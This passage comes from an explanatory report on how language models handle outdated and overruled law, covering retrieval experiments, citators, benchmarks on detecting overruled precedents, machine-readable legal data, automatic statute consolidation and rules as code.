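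When the outdated document had a neutral heading, 30 percent of a Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a Qwen model's became wrong. The rates rose to 66 and 75 percent when the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Under that instruction, the rates across four open models and four fields ranged from 17 percent in software to 91 percent in medicine. Knowing the subject well gave little protection, as GPT-5.5 dropped 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. When the document was current, the open models followed it in 97 to 100 percent of trials.

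Legal software may tell a model to rely only on the texts it receives, as the prompt in the German tests did. This instruction helps keep the model from inventing law or using outdated law from its training, but it also makes the model less likely to point out when a text it receives is out of date.

These percentages may not carry over to a legal research product. The documents in the experiment were very short and gave little more than a year and a recommended approach. A real statute or judgment contains more clues about its age, but also more to distract the model. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades matched human labels on 92.5 percent of a sample of 200.

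### Dates and end dates

A date on the document may not solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with 50 of the changes, for which official sources state when the old answer stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. The models seldom changed their answers.

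The researchers then added a statement of when the old advice stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B now switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 when the statement was a sentence and in all 50 when it was a small table. Smaller models improved less. To check that the large models were using the question's date, the researchers copied the internal activity at that date from one prompt into the other. This changed the preferred answer, but copying the activity at the document's own date had almost no effect. They ran this check on at most 20 items per model.

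Legal retrieval software should therefore pass the validity window to the model along with the text. A passage headed "Article 219, version of 1 January 2018" doesn't show whether a later version exists. If the heading also gives that version's end date, a capable model can compare it with the date of the facts. An end date might have prevented DeepSeek-R1's mistake with the Chinese Securities Law, described earlier.

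Ahmed and colleagues also tried to keep outdated documents from ranking highly by having the search system favour newer ones. They gave it one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, this preference reduced the share of correct answers that turned wrong by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in medicine and law. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. All the questions asked for the current answer, so the test doesn't measure how much favouring newer documents would harm answers about older facts.

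### False authorities and faulty records

Retrieved text can also be false because it was never valid law. Molfetta and colleagues (2026) tested models on legal sources that looked authoritative but were wrong. According to Shah and colleagues' summary, the models trusted these sources too readily and struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones, and larger models appeared more susceptible. Ahmed and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent effect of model size on how often an outdated document made a model change a correct answer. The studies used different material, so both findings may hold. Switching to a larger model would not be a reliable defence in either case.

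Validity dates can be wrong, for example when an index misses an amendment. As described earlier, Shah and colleagues' AI judges caught fewer errors when their record had such gaps. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught most of the errors they had missed because of the gaps, but the warning also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid. A builder of legal software who adds such a warning would have to count both missed errors and false alarms.

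The model could also report a conflict without having to settle it. Suppose an index lacks the German amendment of 2025 and still lists the old rule on tenants' objections as current. A model that learned about the amendment in training could tell the user that the retrieved text may be out of date. Shah and colleagues tried something similar by giving their judge models a code for a record that conflicts with the evidence. On the 24 answers affected by gaps in the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the code 14 times. GPT-5.5 and the open model Gemma 4 26B rarely used it, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did.

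## How do citators tell whether a case is still good law, and can AI do the same?

The date filters described above work for statutes because each version of a provision has an end date, but a judgment has no later versions. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* reads the same today as in 1992, and a reader has to find a later judgment, *Dobbs*, to learn that the Supreme Court has abandoned *Casey*'s standard. Lawyers call a decision "good law" if it still has force as precedent. They check this with a citator, a service that records how later authorities have treated a case or statute.

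The three main American citators disagree surprisingly often about negative treatment. Language models can do parts of the same work, but published tests cover only some of those parts, and the models tested make serious mistakes.

### From a citation to a signal

In 1807 Simon Greenleaf, a lawyer in Maine, based an argument on an English decision without knowing that a court had overturned it. The State Bar of Michigan recounts that this led him to compile an alphabetical list of overruled cases, which first appeared in 1821. In the 1870s, a publishing salesman named Frank Shepard began selling lists of every authority that cited a given case. His product, Shepard's, now belongs to LexisNexis. Its rivals are KeyCite, which the legal database Westlaw introduced in the 1990s, and Bloomberg Law's BCite.

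According to Jenkins Law Library's *Using Case Verification Citators*, a citator traces a case's history through the courts, indicates whether later cases have weakened it, and lists the cases and articles that cite it. Determining whether later cases have weakened a case takes four steps, which *Casey* can illustrate.

1. **Collect the citations.** The service finds every later judgment that cites *Casey*, including *Dobbs*.
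2. **Classify the treatment.** Editors read what each judgment does with *Casey*. A court may follow it, criticise it or overrule it. It may also distinguish it, which means holding that the new facts differ enough for the earlier rule not to apply. A distinguished case remains good law for facts like its own.
3. **Attach the treatment to a point of law.** A long judgment decides several questions, and a later court may reject its answer to only one of them.
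4. **Show a signal.** The service reduces all this to a symbol beside the case's name.

KeyCite's red flag means a case is no longer good law on at least one point. A yellow flag marks milder negative treatment, such as criticism, according to the study site Fiveable. Shepard's also has symbols for positive treatment and neutral discussion, as LexisNexis explains.

This difference makes the companies' own comparisons hard to use. LexisNexis advertises Shepard's as "3x more accurate" because, it says, 94.4 percent of the cases in one study had a Shepard's signal and only 27.2 percent had a KeyCite flag. But a service can raise its count by putting positive symbols on uncontroversial cases, which doesn't show that any of its warnings are right.

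### How often the services disagree

In 2018, Paul Hellyer published an independent comparison of Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He took 357 pairs of cases in which the later case cited the earlier one and at least one of the services had labelled the relationship as negative, then read the judgments to check the labels. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite more than two thirds.

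In a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Kristina Niedringhaus reports that all three services agreed that the treatment was negative in only 53 of the 357 pairs. This figure is low partly because Hellyer left out the many citations that no service had flagged, on which all three presumably agree. For the same reason, his sample can't reveal negative treatment that all three missed.

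The omissions matter little because they involved unpublished decisions, which lawyers rely on less. The wrong labels are more worrying. The US Supreme Court later overruled four cases in the sample, and each service mislabelled at least one of these overrulings. One service gave three of the four cases a weaker label than "overruled". Hellyer also found that such a mistake can spread to the labels of related cases.

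The figures are now eight years old, and the services may have improved. LexisNexis compares Shepard's with KeyCite every year and says Shepard's has come out ahead five times in a row, but the comparison measures how much analysis each service provides. Measuring accuracy would require someone to read the judgments again, as Hellyer did.

People who build free legal tools often have no citator data. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) rejected a search engine for all state and federal case law as too unreliable without information on which cases are still good law. The project instead built a search of earlier legal briefs and added internal documents that contain alerts about overturned cases. The *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work maintained by Congress's research service, does provide a public list of Supreme Court decisions that the Court has expressly overruled.

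### Where one symbol is not enough

A court can overrule only part of a case. In *Chevron* (1984), the Supreme Court required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, and it upheld a rule under the Clean Air Act on that basis. The Court overruled this doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), but it stated that the specific holdings of earlier cases that had used the doctrine, including *Chevron*'s holding on the Clean Air Act, remain precedents. A red flag on *Chevron* is therefore correct for the doctrine but misleading for the Clean Air Act holding. Retrieval software that removed every red-flagged case from its index would lose that holding even though it is still valid.

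*Loper Bright* also affects the thousands of decisions that relied on *Chevron*. Suppose a court of appeals upheld a fishing regulation in 1999 because the agency's reading of the statute was reasonable. The ruling on that regulation remains precedent, but a lawyer can no longer use the court's reasoning to defend a new regulation. Neither "overruled" nor "good law" describes such a case well.

A judgment that merely restates *Casey*'s "undue burden" test for abortion laws is no longer a guide to the federal constitution, even if no court has overruled that judgment by name. *Hallucination-Free?*, the Stanford study of commercial research tools, describes how Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the undue burden test and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and it had a positive Shepard's symbol, but the answer relied on the case's description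 of *Casey*.

Software could catch this error by also checking the case from which the cited judgment took its rule. But it would then flag every decision that relied on *Chevron*, including those whose holdings survive. The check could identify cases for a lawyer to read, but it couldn't determine whether they are still good law.

Sometimes a court abandons a precedent without using the word "overrule". In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Supreme Court said it had "long ago abandoned" the test from *Lemon v. Kurtzman*, a 1971 decision on church and state, but the majority did not say it was overruling *Lemon*. A citator's editor has to decide whether such a statement justifies giving the older case the strongest warning.

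A legislature can also displace a case. In *Graham County*, the Supreme Court found that the time limit for certain claims under the False Claims Act was ambiguous, and Congress then amended the Act to clarify it. A citator that collects only later judgments will miss such a change until a court mentions it, so it also needs links from cases to the statutes they interpret. When the Stanford study tested Lexis+ AI on this example, it corrected the outdated premise in the question and cited the amended section.

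A citator also has to record when each treatment happened, because the order of events can determine whether a decision is still good law. In common-law systems, a decision made in ignorance of a binding precedent is *per incuriam* and doesn't bind later courts. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) expresses such rules in formal logic. Suppose a court in 2010 decided a case against a precedent from 1990. If a higher court had overruled that precedent in 2005, the 2010 decision stands because the precedent was no longer binding. The overruling usually applies to earlier facts, as explained above, but it doesn't make a decision that correctly followed the precedent in 2000 *per incuriam*.

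### Can a model find the overruled case?

In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of cases from the *Constitution Annotated*, each consisting of a Supreme Court decision and the case or cases it expressly overruled. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words including any dissents. They had three tasks: name the overruled case, confirm that the later decision had overruled the earlier one, and reject the reverse claim. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

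| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reverse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.9 | 11.9 | 92.0 |

In the first task, an answer was marked correct only if it named every overruled case. For example, *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two earlier decisions, and one model named only the more recent. Other wrong answers named a case that the judgment discussed but did not overrule, or one that it didn't mention.

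Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on the second task, which should have been easier because the question named both cases. It answered "unknown" 131 times. On the first task it had named the right case in 173 of the 236 judgments, so the "unknown" answers seem to reflect the form of the question as well as a failure to understand the text. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it wrongly denied 55 overrulings, which is the more dangerous mistake for a lawyer.

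The correct answer was always "true" in the second task and always "false" in the third. A model that called every pair of cases an overruling would have scored 100 percent on the second task. To show that a model can tell overruled cases from those that are still good law, the test would also need pairs in which the later court followed or distinguished the earlier case.

Results on the first task were worse for older judgments. GPT-5 named the right case in 82 percent of decisions from 1954 onwards, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953 and 35 percent of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75 to 72 and then 65 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and mostly modern training data. The models may also have learned the famous modern overrulings in training, which would make them less dependent on the text of the judgment. The oldest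 group has only 17 pairs, so its percentages are rough.

Some answers were chronologically impossible. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was asked to name the case that *Garland v. Washington* (1914) overruled, it answered *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided in 1925. The same model rejected most of the reversed claims in the third task, so it could usually compare two dates when both appeared in the question. Software can reliably catch these errors by discarding any "overruled" case newer than the judgment that supposedly overruled it.

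All five models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easier than a citator's work, because the researchers had already found the right judgments, and each one expressly overruled an earlier case.

### Can a model choose the right label?

In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested the classification step on Hellyer's data. They left out pairs on which experts might reasonably disagree and pairs whose later judgment they couldn't obtain from CourtListener, a free database. Four models classified the remaining 239 pairs using five broad labels and, separately, 16 narrower ones of the kind that commercial citators use.

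Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the broad labels, at 79.1 percent, and GPT-5-mini did best on the narrow ones, at 67.7 percent. But "limited or distinguished" was a correct broad label for 156 of the 239 pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 65 percent. Qwen3-30B scored lower than that, at 53 percent, when its prompt included three worked examples.

Errors on the rarer, more serious labels matter more. Gemini missed nine of the 30 pairs in which the later judgment overruled or reversed the earlier case, or recognised that another court had done so. GPT-5-mini gave the narrow label "overruled" in only two of the six pairs where it applied.

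Demir and Canbaz therefore also measured how serious each error was by scoring the labels from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case. Labelling an invalidated case as neutral is a four-point error, while labelling it as criticised is a one-point error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 0.39 points, the lowest of the four models on the broad labels. The many easy pairs keep that average low despite the nine missed invalidations.

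The models can mistake a court's rejection of an argument about a precedent for a limit on the precedent itself. In one example, a court corrected a claimant who had read too much into an earlier case, *Kail v. Heckler*. The model concluded that the court had limited *Kail*, but the court had treated it neutrally. In another pair of cases, a court criticised a precedent and refused to follow it. The model chose "criticized or questioned" and the answer key had "not followed", though a lawyer could defend either label.

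Shepard's and KeyCite also mislabelled about a third of Hellyer's pairs, but that doesn't show that the models now match them, because a citator has to find the later judgments itself, while the models received one pair at a time. The paper is also inconsistent about what text the models received. Its account of the experiment describes selected paragraphs that discuss the earlier case, but its limitations section describes the full judgment, which would be much harder to classify.

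### Overruled law in commercial research tools

Companies that own a citator can connect it to a language model. The Stanford researchers tested three such products in spring 2024 with 202 preregistered questions and found several errors about overruled law. One error concerned a California rule, from a case called *Arturo D.*, on searching a driver's car for identity documents. Lexis+ AI presented the rule as valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it.

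Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI applied *Casey*'s undue burden test as current law, even though its search had found the right information. The three articles it cited all discussed the end of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe* in its title.

Westlaw's tool had a less obvious problem. Many times, it stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. One answer repeated a limit on a court's powers from a Missouri appeals court decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The researchers suspect that the software writes the text first, then adds citations and leaves out any case with a red flag, but they couldn't confirm this from outside the company. If they are right, the software kept the false statement but omitted the citation that would have helped a lawyer notice the error.

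The same tool claimed that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A simple rule in the formal model described above would catch this error: a court can't overrule a decision that binds it.

The study counts overruled cases as "inapplicable authority", together with cases from the wrong court or jurisdiction or about the wrong statute, and doesn't give a separate error rate for them. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38 percent of the false or misleading answers from Lexis+ AI, 34 percent of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23 percent of those from Westlaw's tool.

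These results no longer describe the products. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and the researchers did not evaluate it. Repeating the study takes a lot of work because LexisNexis's terms of service prohibit automated access and lawyers have to read every answer and the cases it cites. A repeat study should report citations to overruled cases separately.

### What an incomplete record does to an AI judge

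A builder might instead have one model write the answer and a second model judge it against a citator. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with internet standards, described earlier, AI judges missed more errors when their record had gaps. The publisher of these standards records which document has replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that cited the old document after the new one had replaced it. They gave an AI judge the answer and both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, with any sentence announcing the replacement removed from the abstracts.

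With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup program would have caught all of them, so we learn little about the judges from this result. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught, first without a record and then with the faulty record in three forms.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
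|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had the same two documents every time, so the extra line from the record accounts for the difference. All of Gemini's 23 misses, and most of the other judges', were approvals without comment. When the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, every judge again caught fewer errors with the record than without it, though 12 replacements were in both halves.

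The third column matters most for citators. "No replacement recorded" is true, much like the absence of a flag beside a case, but most judges treated it almost as if it meant "in force", so careful wording alone is a weak safeguard. The explicit warning worked better for three of the judges but brought back false alarms about documents that a later one had updated but not replaced. This mistake resembles treating a distinguished case as overruled.

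The figures also suggest an arrangement in which a program first looks up every citation in the record and rejects those with a recorded replacement, and the judge then checks the rest from the texts alone. Adding the 24 errors that the lookup catches to those in the "texts alone" column gives 47 of 48 for Gemini and GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 37 for Gemma. With the record and a warning, Gemini caught 46, GPT-5.5 caught 47, Claude caught 41 and Gemma caught 29. The change would help Gemma most, but Gemma's false alarms on the 48 updated documents would rise from one to six.

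Internet standards are simpler than case law. A new standard often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces, and the judges did worse when it didn't. From the texts alone, Gemma caught 29 of the 33 replacements with nearly identical titles but only two of the other 15. *Dobbs* and *Casey* have different names and facts. But *Dobbs* expressly overrules *Casey*, and the researchers had removed such statements from the standards they tested.

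The judges also had the newer document. A legal research tool that retrieves *Casey* without *Dobbs* gives its judge no newer case to compare it with, and if the citator has missed the overruling too, the judge can rely only on what it learned in training. The tool should therefore also search for later judgments that cite the case, even when the citator hasn't flagged it.

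## Where can a machine get an official, dated text of the law?

A date filter works only if someone has recorded when each version of a provision was in force. The French government records these dates. Germany has no public, legally authoritative, machine-readable archive of old versions, so Prior and colleagues took them from buzer.de, a private website, for their 2026 benchmark. Even where a government publishes dated texts, the machine-readable version is often not legally binding.

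### What a program needs

De Martim points out that amending acts typically give only the new wording, as the AI Omnibus does. Anyone who wants the text for a past date therefore has to apply a series of changes in the right order. In the invented tenancy example from the first section, the limit on deposits fell from three months' rent to one month's rent on 1 July 2026. The amending act might contain only an instruction to replace "three months' rent" with "one month's rent" in section 12.

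To answer questions about this rule, a program needs an identifier for section 12 that stays the same when the text changes, and a separate identifier for each version. It also needs each version's start and end dates, and a link to the act that produced it, which may contain a transitional clause. It needs an application programming interface (API) to request all this without copying web pages designed for people.

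Akoma Ntoso is an international standard for marking up legislation, judgments and parliamentary records. It grew out of a United Nations project for African parliaments and uses XML, a format that puts labelled tags around pieces of text. The amended section might look like this, with the surrounding tags left out:

```xml
1  <FRBRuri value="/akn/xx/act/2010/5/eng@2026-07-01"/>
2  <eventRef eId="e2" date="2026-07-01" type="amendment" source="#act9"/>
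3  <temporalGroup eId="p2"><timeInterval start="#e2" refersTo="#inForce"/></temporalGroup>
4  <section eId="sec_12" period="#p2">
5    <num>12</num>
6    <content><p>A deposit may not exceed one month's rent.</p></content>
7  </section>
```

- Line 1 identifies this version of the act. The part before "eng" stands for Act 5 of 2010 in the invented country "xx" and stays the same. The rest gives the language and the date of the version.
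- Line 2 records the amendment of 1 July 2026 and points to the act that made it.
- Line 3 defines a period that starts with this amendment. It has no end because the version is still in force.
- Line 4 opens section 12 and assigns it to that period.
- Lines 5 and 6 contain the section number and the text that people read, and line 7 closes the section.

If parliament later renumbers the section, another attribute can keep its original label. This would help with cases like the renumbered Chinese rule on takeover bids.

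*The linked legal data landscape* (Filtz, Kirrane and Polleres, 2021) describes the European Legislation Identifier (ELI) as a specification for web identifiers, with suggested vocabularies for describing legal documents. ELI does not mark up the text itself. EUR-Lex builds each identifier from the type of document, the year and the number, so the AI Omnibus has the identifier "reg/2026/1744/oj". ELI also has fields for the dates mentioned earlier and for the acts that a new act amends. A related standard, ECLI, identifies court decisions.

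The US House of Representatives publishes the United States Code in a third format, United States Legislative Markup. In this format, the general savings clause discussed earlier has the identifier "/us/usc/t1/s109", for title 1, section 109. The format has fields for the start and end of a provision's validity, but a release of the Code generally contains only the text that was current when it was published. To get older text, a program has to use earlier releases.

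### What four countries offer

| Service | Past versions | Usual delay | Status of the consolidated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| legislation.gov.uk (UK) | Yes, mostly from 1991 | Varies by act | Official site, but may not be fully up to date |
| Légifrance (France) | Yes, by article | About three days | For information only |
| eCFR (US federal regulations) | Yes, from January 2017 | A few days | Not the official edition |
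| Gesetze im Internet (Germany) | No | Two to five days | For information only |

A request to legislation.gov.uk can include a date. For 10 August 2016, for example, the site returns a version of the *Compulsory Purchase (Vesting Declarations) Act 1981* (2016) that was replaced on 3 February 2017. According to the *Legislation.gov.uk data reuse documentation*, the site's version history begins on 1 February 1991 for most legislation that editors first revised before March 2019.

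Access to Law's *Legislation.gov.uk* reports that over 95 percent of the Acts on the site are fully up to date, but editors have revised only some of the secondary legislation. A statement quoted by infolaw says the site lists all amendments since 2002, even those not yet worked into the text. The site shows this list only beside the latest or a future version, so a program that requests the text for 2016 gets no warning if a relevant change is missing. An AI judge might take that silence as confirmation, as the judges in Shah and colleagues' experiment did. The program should therefore also request the latest version and its list of changes.

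Légifrance lets users request either just the current text of an article or every version of it, each with its own identifier, start date, end date and status, such as repealed or not yet in force. Cymbler and colleagues used these dates to link 32,034 court decisions on tax to the versions in force when the courts decided them. In an audit, 98 to 99 percent of the links were correct.

The eCFR, the continuously updated edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lets programs request the text for a particular day. It covers rules made by federal agencies, not statutes passed by Congress.

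Germany publishes current federal law as XML. *Bundesrecht* (2026) converts these files into a dataset of 6,873 laws and regulations, with separate fields for paragraphs and numbered items. Researchers have saved the files every day since 2019 to build a history of the law, but this archive can't show how the law stood before then.

A new German portal for federal law is to include past and future versions of laws and an open API. According to DigitalService's *New Legal Information Portal*, the pilot began in 2025 and completion is planned for 2028. States and municipalities publish their own rules elsewhere. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, argues in *Open Data in der Justiz* (2026) that they should be able to connect their collections to the portal.

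### Which text is binding

Since 1 January 2023, only the online edition of Germany's Federal Law Gazette has been legally binding, according to the Publications Office of the EU's *European Forum of Official Gazettes*. The consolidated texts and translations are not official versions, according to the Federal Law Gazette's website. In France, too, consolidated texts are for information only. If one contains an error, the gazette prevails, although the gazette may contain only a list of replacements and insertions.

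The United States is a partial exception because Congress has enacted some titles of the US Code as statutes, so their text is legal evidence of the law. The other titles are only presumptive evidence, which the original acts can rebut. A legal research tool should therefore quote the consolidated text for readability and link to the binding text.

Silber (2023) explains in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* that civil servants in France enter the changes by hand. Delays can be much longer than the official targets. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025) report in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* that a German act on data protection in telecommunications took effect on 14 May 2024 but was still missing from the consolidated text on 30 July 2025.

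They also describe a court that applied outdated law. In October 2019, the highest administrative court of Baden-Württemberg prohibited evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. It relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017. The new limits, which allowed five more decibels, should have applied because the building permit dated from November 2018.

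Official translations add another delay. On Gesetze im Internet, the English version of Germany's act on members of parliament includes an amendment of October 2021 and has a warning that the German text may be more recent. A model that answers in English may have learned the translation better than the German text.

### Court decisions are harder to get

Anyone may read, store and reuse Germany's gazette free of charge, according to the Bundestag's research service. German court decisions are much less accessible. Bitkom cites an analysis by the broadcaster SWR, which found that public databases contained about 3.5 percent of civil and administrative court decisions from 2023 and 2024. For civil cases in the regional courts the figure was 1.3 percent, while the highest federal courts publish almost everything. Bitkom represents companies that want this data, but a report on the website of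 the data protection authority LDA Brandenburg also puts the publication rate for first-instance decisions in the low single digits.

German courts decide case by case what is worth publishing, and staff have to remove personal details first. The published decisions are therefore unusual cases, and a model can't learn from them how courts routinely apply a rule. In May 2026, Bavaria began a project that uses AI to help anonymise and publish 50,000 decisions. Since 2016, French law has required that court decisions be published.

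Even a published decision may come with restrictions on its use. Opinio Iuris' *Aktuelle Nachrichten* reproduces a notice from Germany's Federal Administrative Court that makes one decision free only for non-commercial use. The UK's National Archives offers judgments free of charge but requires a separate licence for computational analysis. In the United States, federal judgments are not copyrighted, but publishers can own the copyright in the summaries they add. In February 2025, a federal judge ruled that the start-up Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Westlaw's summaries to build a rival search tool. Ross appealed the ruling.

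### Can a language model consolidate a statute?

If the government doesn't publish old versions, a model might reconstruct them from the gazette. Prior, Hof and colleagues tested this on four German statutes. They used GPT-4.1 to extract amendments and their effective dates from 140 PDF issues of the gazette. They then gave a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, the old XML text of a section and the amendment, and asked it to return the new text. They compared its output with the government's consolidated version and counted a result as exact only if every visible character matched.

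The evaluation had 908 tests with a single amendment and 117 with chains averaging 2.8 amendments. In the chains, the model had to build on its own earlier output.

| Statute | Single amendments, exact | Chains, exact |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 76% | 29% |
| Civil Code | 59% | 56% |
| Commercial Code | 53% | 27% |
| Income Tax Act | 30% | 2% |
| All four | 50% | 21% |

The Civil Code figure for chains is based on only nine cases. The overall drop is about what accumulating errors would produce. If each amendment failed independently at the single-amendment rate for its statute, about 25 of the 117 chains would be exact, and 24 were.

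Textual similarity scores can be high even when the text contains a serious legal error. The Income Tax Act had the lowest share of exact results but the highest semantic similarity score, at 0.99 out of 1. Its sections can be long, and one wrong amount barely changes the score. Suppose volunteer board members have reduced liability if their pay is below a certain limit, and an amendment raises that limit from 3,000 to 5,000 euros. A model that keeps the old figure will reproduce nearly the whole section correctly, but some board members will wrongly conclude that they are liable for ordinary negligence.

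A legal expert reviewed 100 inexact results. In 36, the error materially changed the section, and in another 12 it was major or affected important rights. If these results are typical of the single-amendment tests, roughly a quarter of the model's outputs materially changed the law. The expert judged that 78 of the 100 needed at most a single-sentence correction, but such a correction is easy only once someone has found the error.

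These figures measure the whole process, including converting the PDFs to text and applying the amendments. The conversion introduced errors, and the researchers blame these especially for the poor results on the Income Tax Act. A newer model would probably do better but couldn't reliably restore text lost in conversion. The researchers also excluded five gazette issues with backdated amendments, because the daily archive they used as an answer key doesn't reflect such changes. They conclude that people must treat every output as a draft and check it.

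Results from older methods suggest that the format of the source matters a great deal. Prior, Hof and colleagues cite a 2008 Japanese system that used 16 text patterns to apply amendments and reached 99.47 percent accuracy on structured files. A similar Greek system worked from inconsistent PDFs and reached only 37.1 percent, or 59.4 percent after manual corrections. The languages also differ, so format can't explain the whole gap. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025) reports a success rate of over 63 percent for a generative model on a difficult French bill, but more than half of the real amendments were too long for the model.

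Silber's tool instead translates each French amending act into a small program that makes the changes. A lawyer can inspect the program before it runs, which is easier than searching a finished statute for a wrong word. Legislatures could avoid much of this work by publishing each amendment as structured instructions.

### Rules as code

A dated text still has to be read and applied. Under an approach called rules as code, a government also publishes the rule as a program, ideally alongside the text. Suppose a country pays households a heating allowance of 60 euros a month if their monthly income is no more than 1,500 euros, and raises this limit to 1,700 euros from July 2026. OpenFisca, a free software platform that began in France, keeps such amounts in a file with their start dates:

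```yaml
income_limit:
  values:
    2025-01-01: {value: 1500}
    2026-07-01: {value: 1700}
```

A short formula, written in the Python programming language, applies them:

```python
def formula(household, period, parameters):
    income = household("monthly_income", period)
    limit = parameters(period).income_limit
    return 60 * (income <= limit)
```

The formula looks up the household's income and the limit for the given month. The comparison in the last line counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. For a household with an income of 1,600 euros, the program returns 0 euros for June 2026 and 60 euros for July. It will still return 0 for June 2026 if someone runs it in 2028, so it avoids both post-cutoff staleness and recency bias as long as someone keeps the file of limits up to date.

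Catala, a programming language developed by researchers in France, is designed to follow the structure of a statute. Programmers write each piece of code directly below the legal passage it implements, so that a lawyer can check them together. The same limit could look like this:

```text
definition income_limit equals $1,500

exception definition income_limit
  under condition benefit_month >= |2026-07-01|
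  consequence equals $1,700
```

The general rule comes first, and the exception overrides it when its condition holds. If two exceptions with conflicting results apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of silently choosing one.

Supporters argue that agencies, payroll companies and advice services already have to turn such rules into software, and that a shared official version would spare them that work and some of the mistakes. Writing the code can also uncover existing mistakes, as when Catala's developers encoded France's family benefit rules and found a bug in the official calculator. A legislature can test a coded draft rule on sample households before voting on it.

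The main objection is that code fixes one reading of a text that may have several. Suppose the amending act applies the higher limit "to claims from 1 July 2026", and the household applied on 20 June for an allowance starting in July. The phrase could refer to the month someone claims for or to the day they submit the form. The programs above use the month, so the household gets 60 euros, but under the other reading it would get nothing. A court might settle the question, but until then the programmer's reading applies to everyone.

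Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how much harm a coded rule can do. The government calculated people's supposed benefit debts by averaging their annual income across fortnights, although the law based benefits on what they earned in each fortnight. The government wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

Supporters of rules as code reply that such systems will exist anyway, and that publishing the code lets outsiders spot dubious readings of the law. The legislature can specify that the text of the law prevails over the code. Programmers can also leave terms such as "reasonable excuse" for a person to judge, or encode both readings of a disputed phrase and flag the households for which the two readings give different results.

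These replies work well for published code that people can challenge, but less well where everyone relies on the same program. Few people will go to court over 60 euros, so the programmer's interpretation of the law may go unchallenged for years.

### Language models as translators and readers

Writing such programs by hand is slow, so researchers have asked language models to do it. In 2025, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme calculated tax by combining language models with a solver, a separate program that works out the logical consequences of rules. The system did much better when it was given the tax rules already translated into code, along with similar cases as examples. This suggests having experts check the code for each rule once and using a model only to translate the facts of each new case. The model can still get those facts wrong, including the date. Georgetown University's Beeck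 Center also experimented in 2025 with generating code from US rules on food assistance and health insurance, and its work also suggests that expert review is still needed.

An AI agent can also fetch the official text itself. Developers increasingly connect agents to databases through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside tools. Glama lists a connector for the German test portal, and MCPBundles' *UK Legislation* describes a British one. Both draw on official data, but third parties built them. An error in a connector can therefore give an agent the wrong version of a law even if the government's data is correct.

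According to a comment in the German connector's code, a law and its individual versions have separate addresses. MCPBundles advertises current texts and "historical" ones, meaning texts as originally enacted. For a compulsory purchase in August 2016, an agent might need the version of the 1981 Act in force that month, rather than the current or original text.

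## Can a model's own knowledge of law be updated without retraining it?

Besides giving a model a dated database to read, a provider could change the model's weights so that it answers correctly from memory. Training a large model from scratch after every amendment would cost far too much, so researchers have tried cheaper methods. Some of these can make a model recite a new article almost perfectly, but they have been much less successful at getting it to apply the article to a case. The main legal studies did not test whether the model still applies the old rule to facts from before the amendment.

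### Continued training and add-on modules

In continued training, a developer runs new text through a finished model and adjusts its weights as in pretraining. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained this way on 200 GB of text. Only a fifth of it was legal text. The developers added the rest to preserve the model's general abilities, because models trained only on new material tend to lose what they learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

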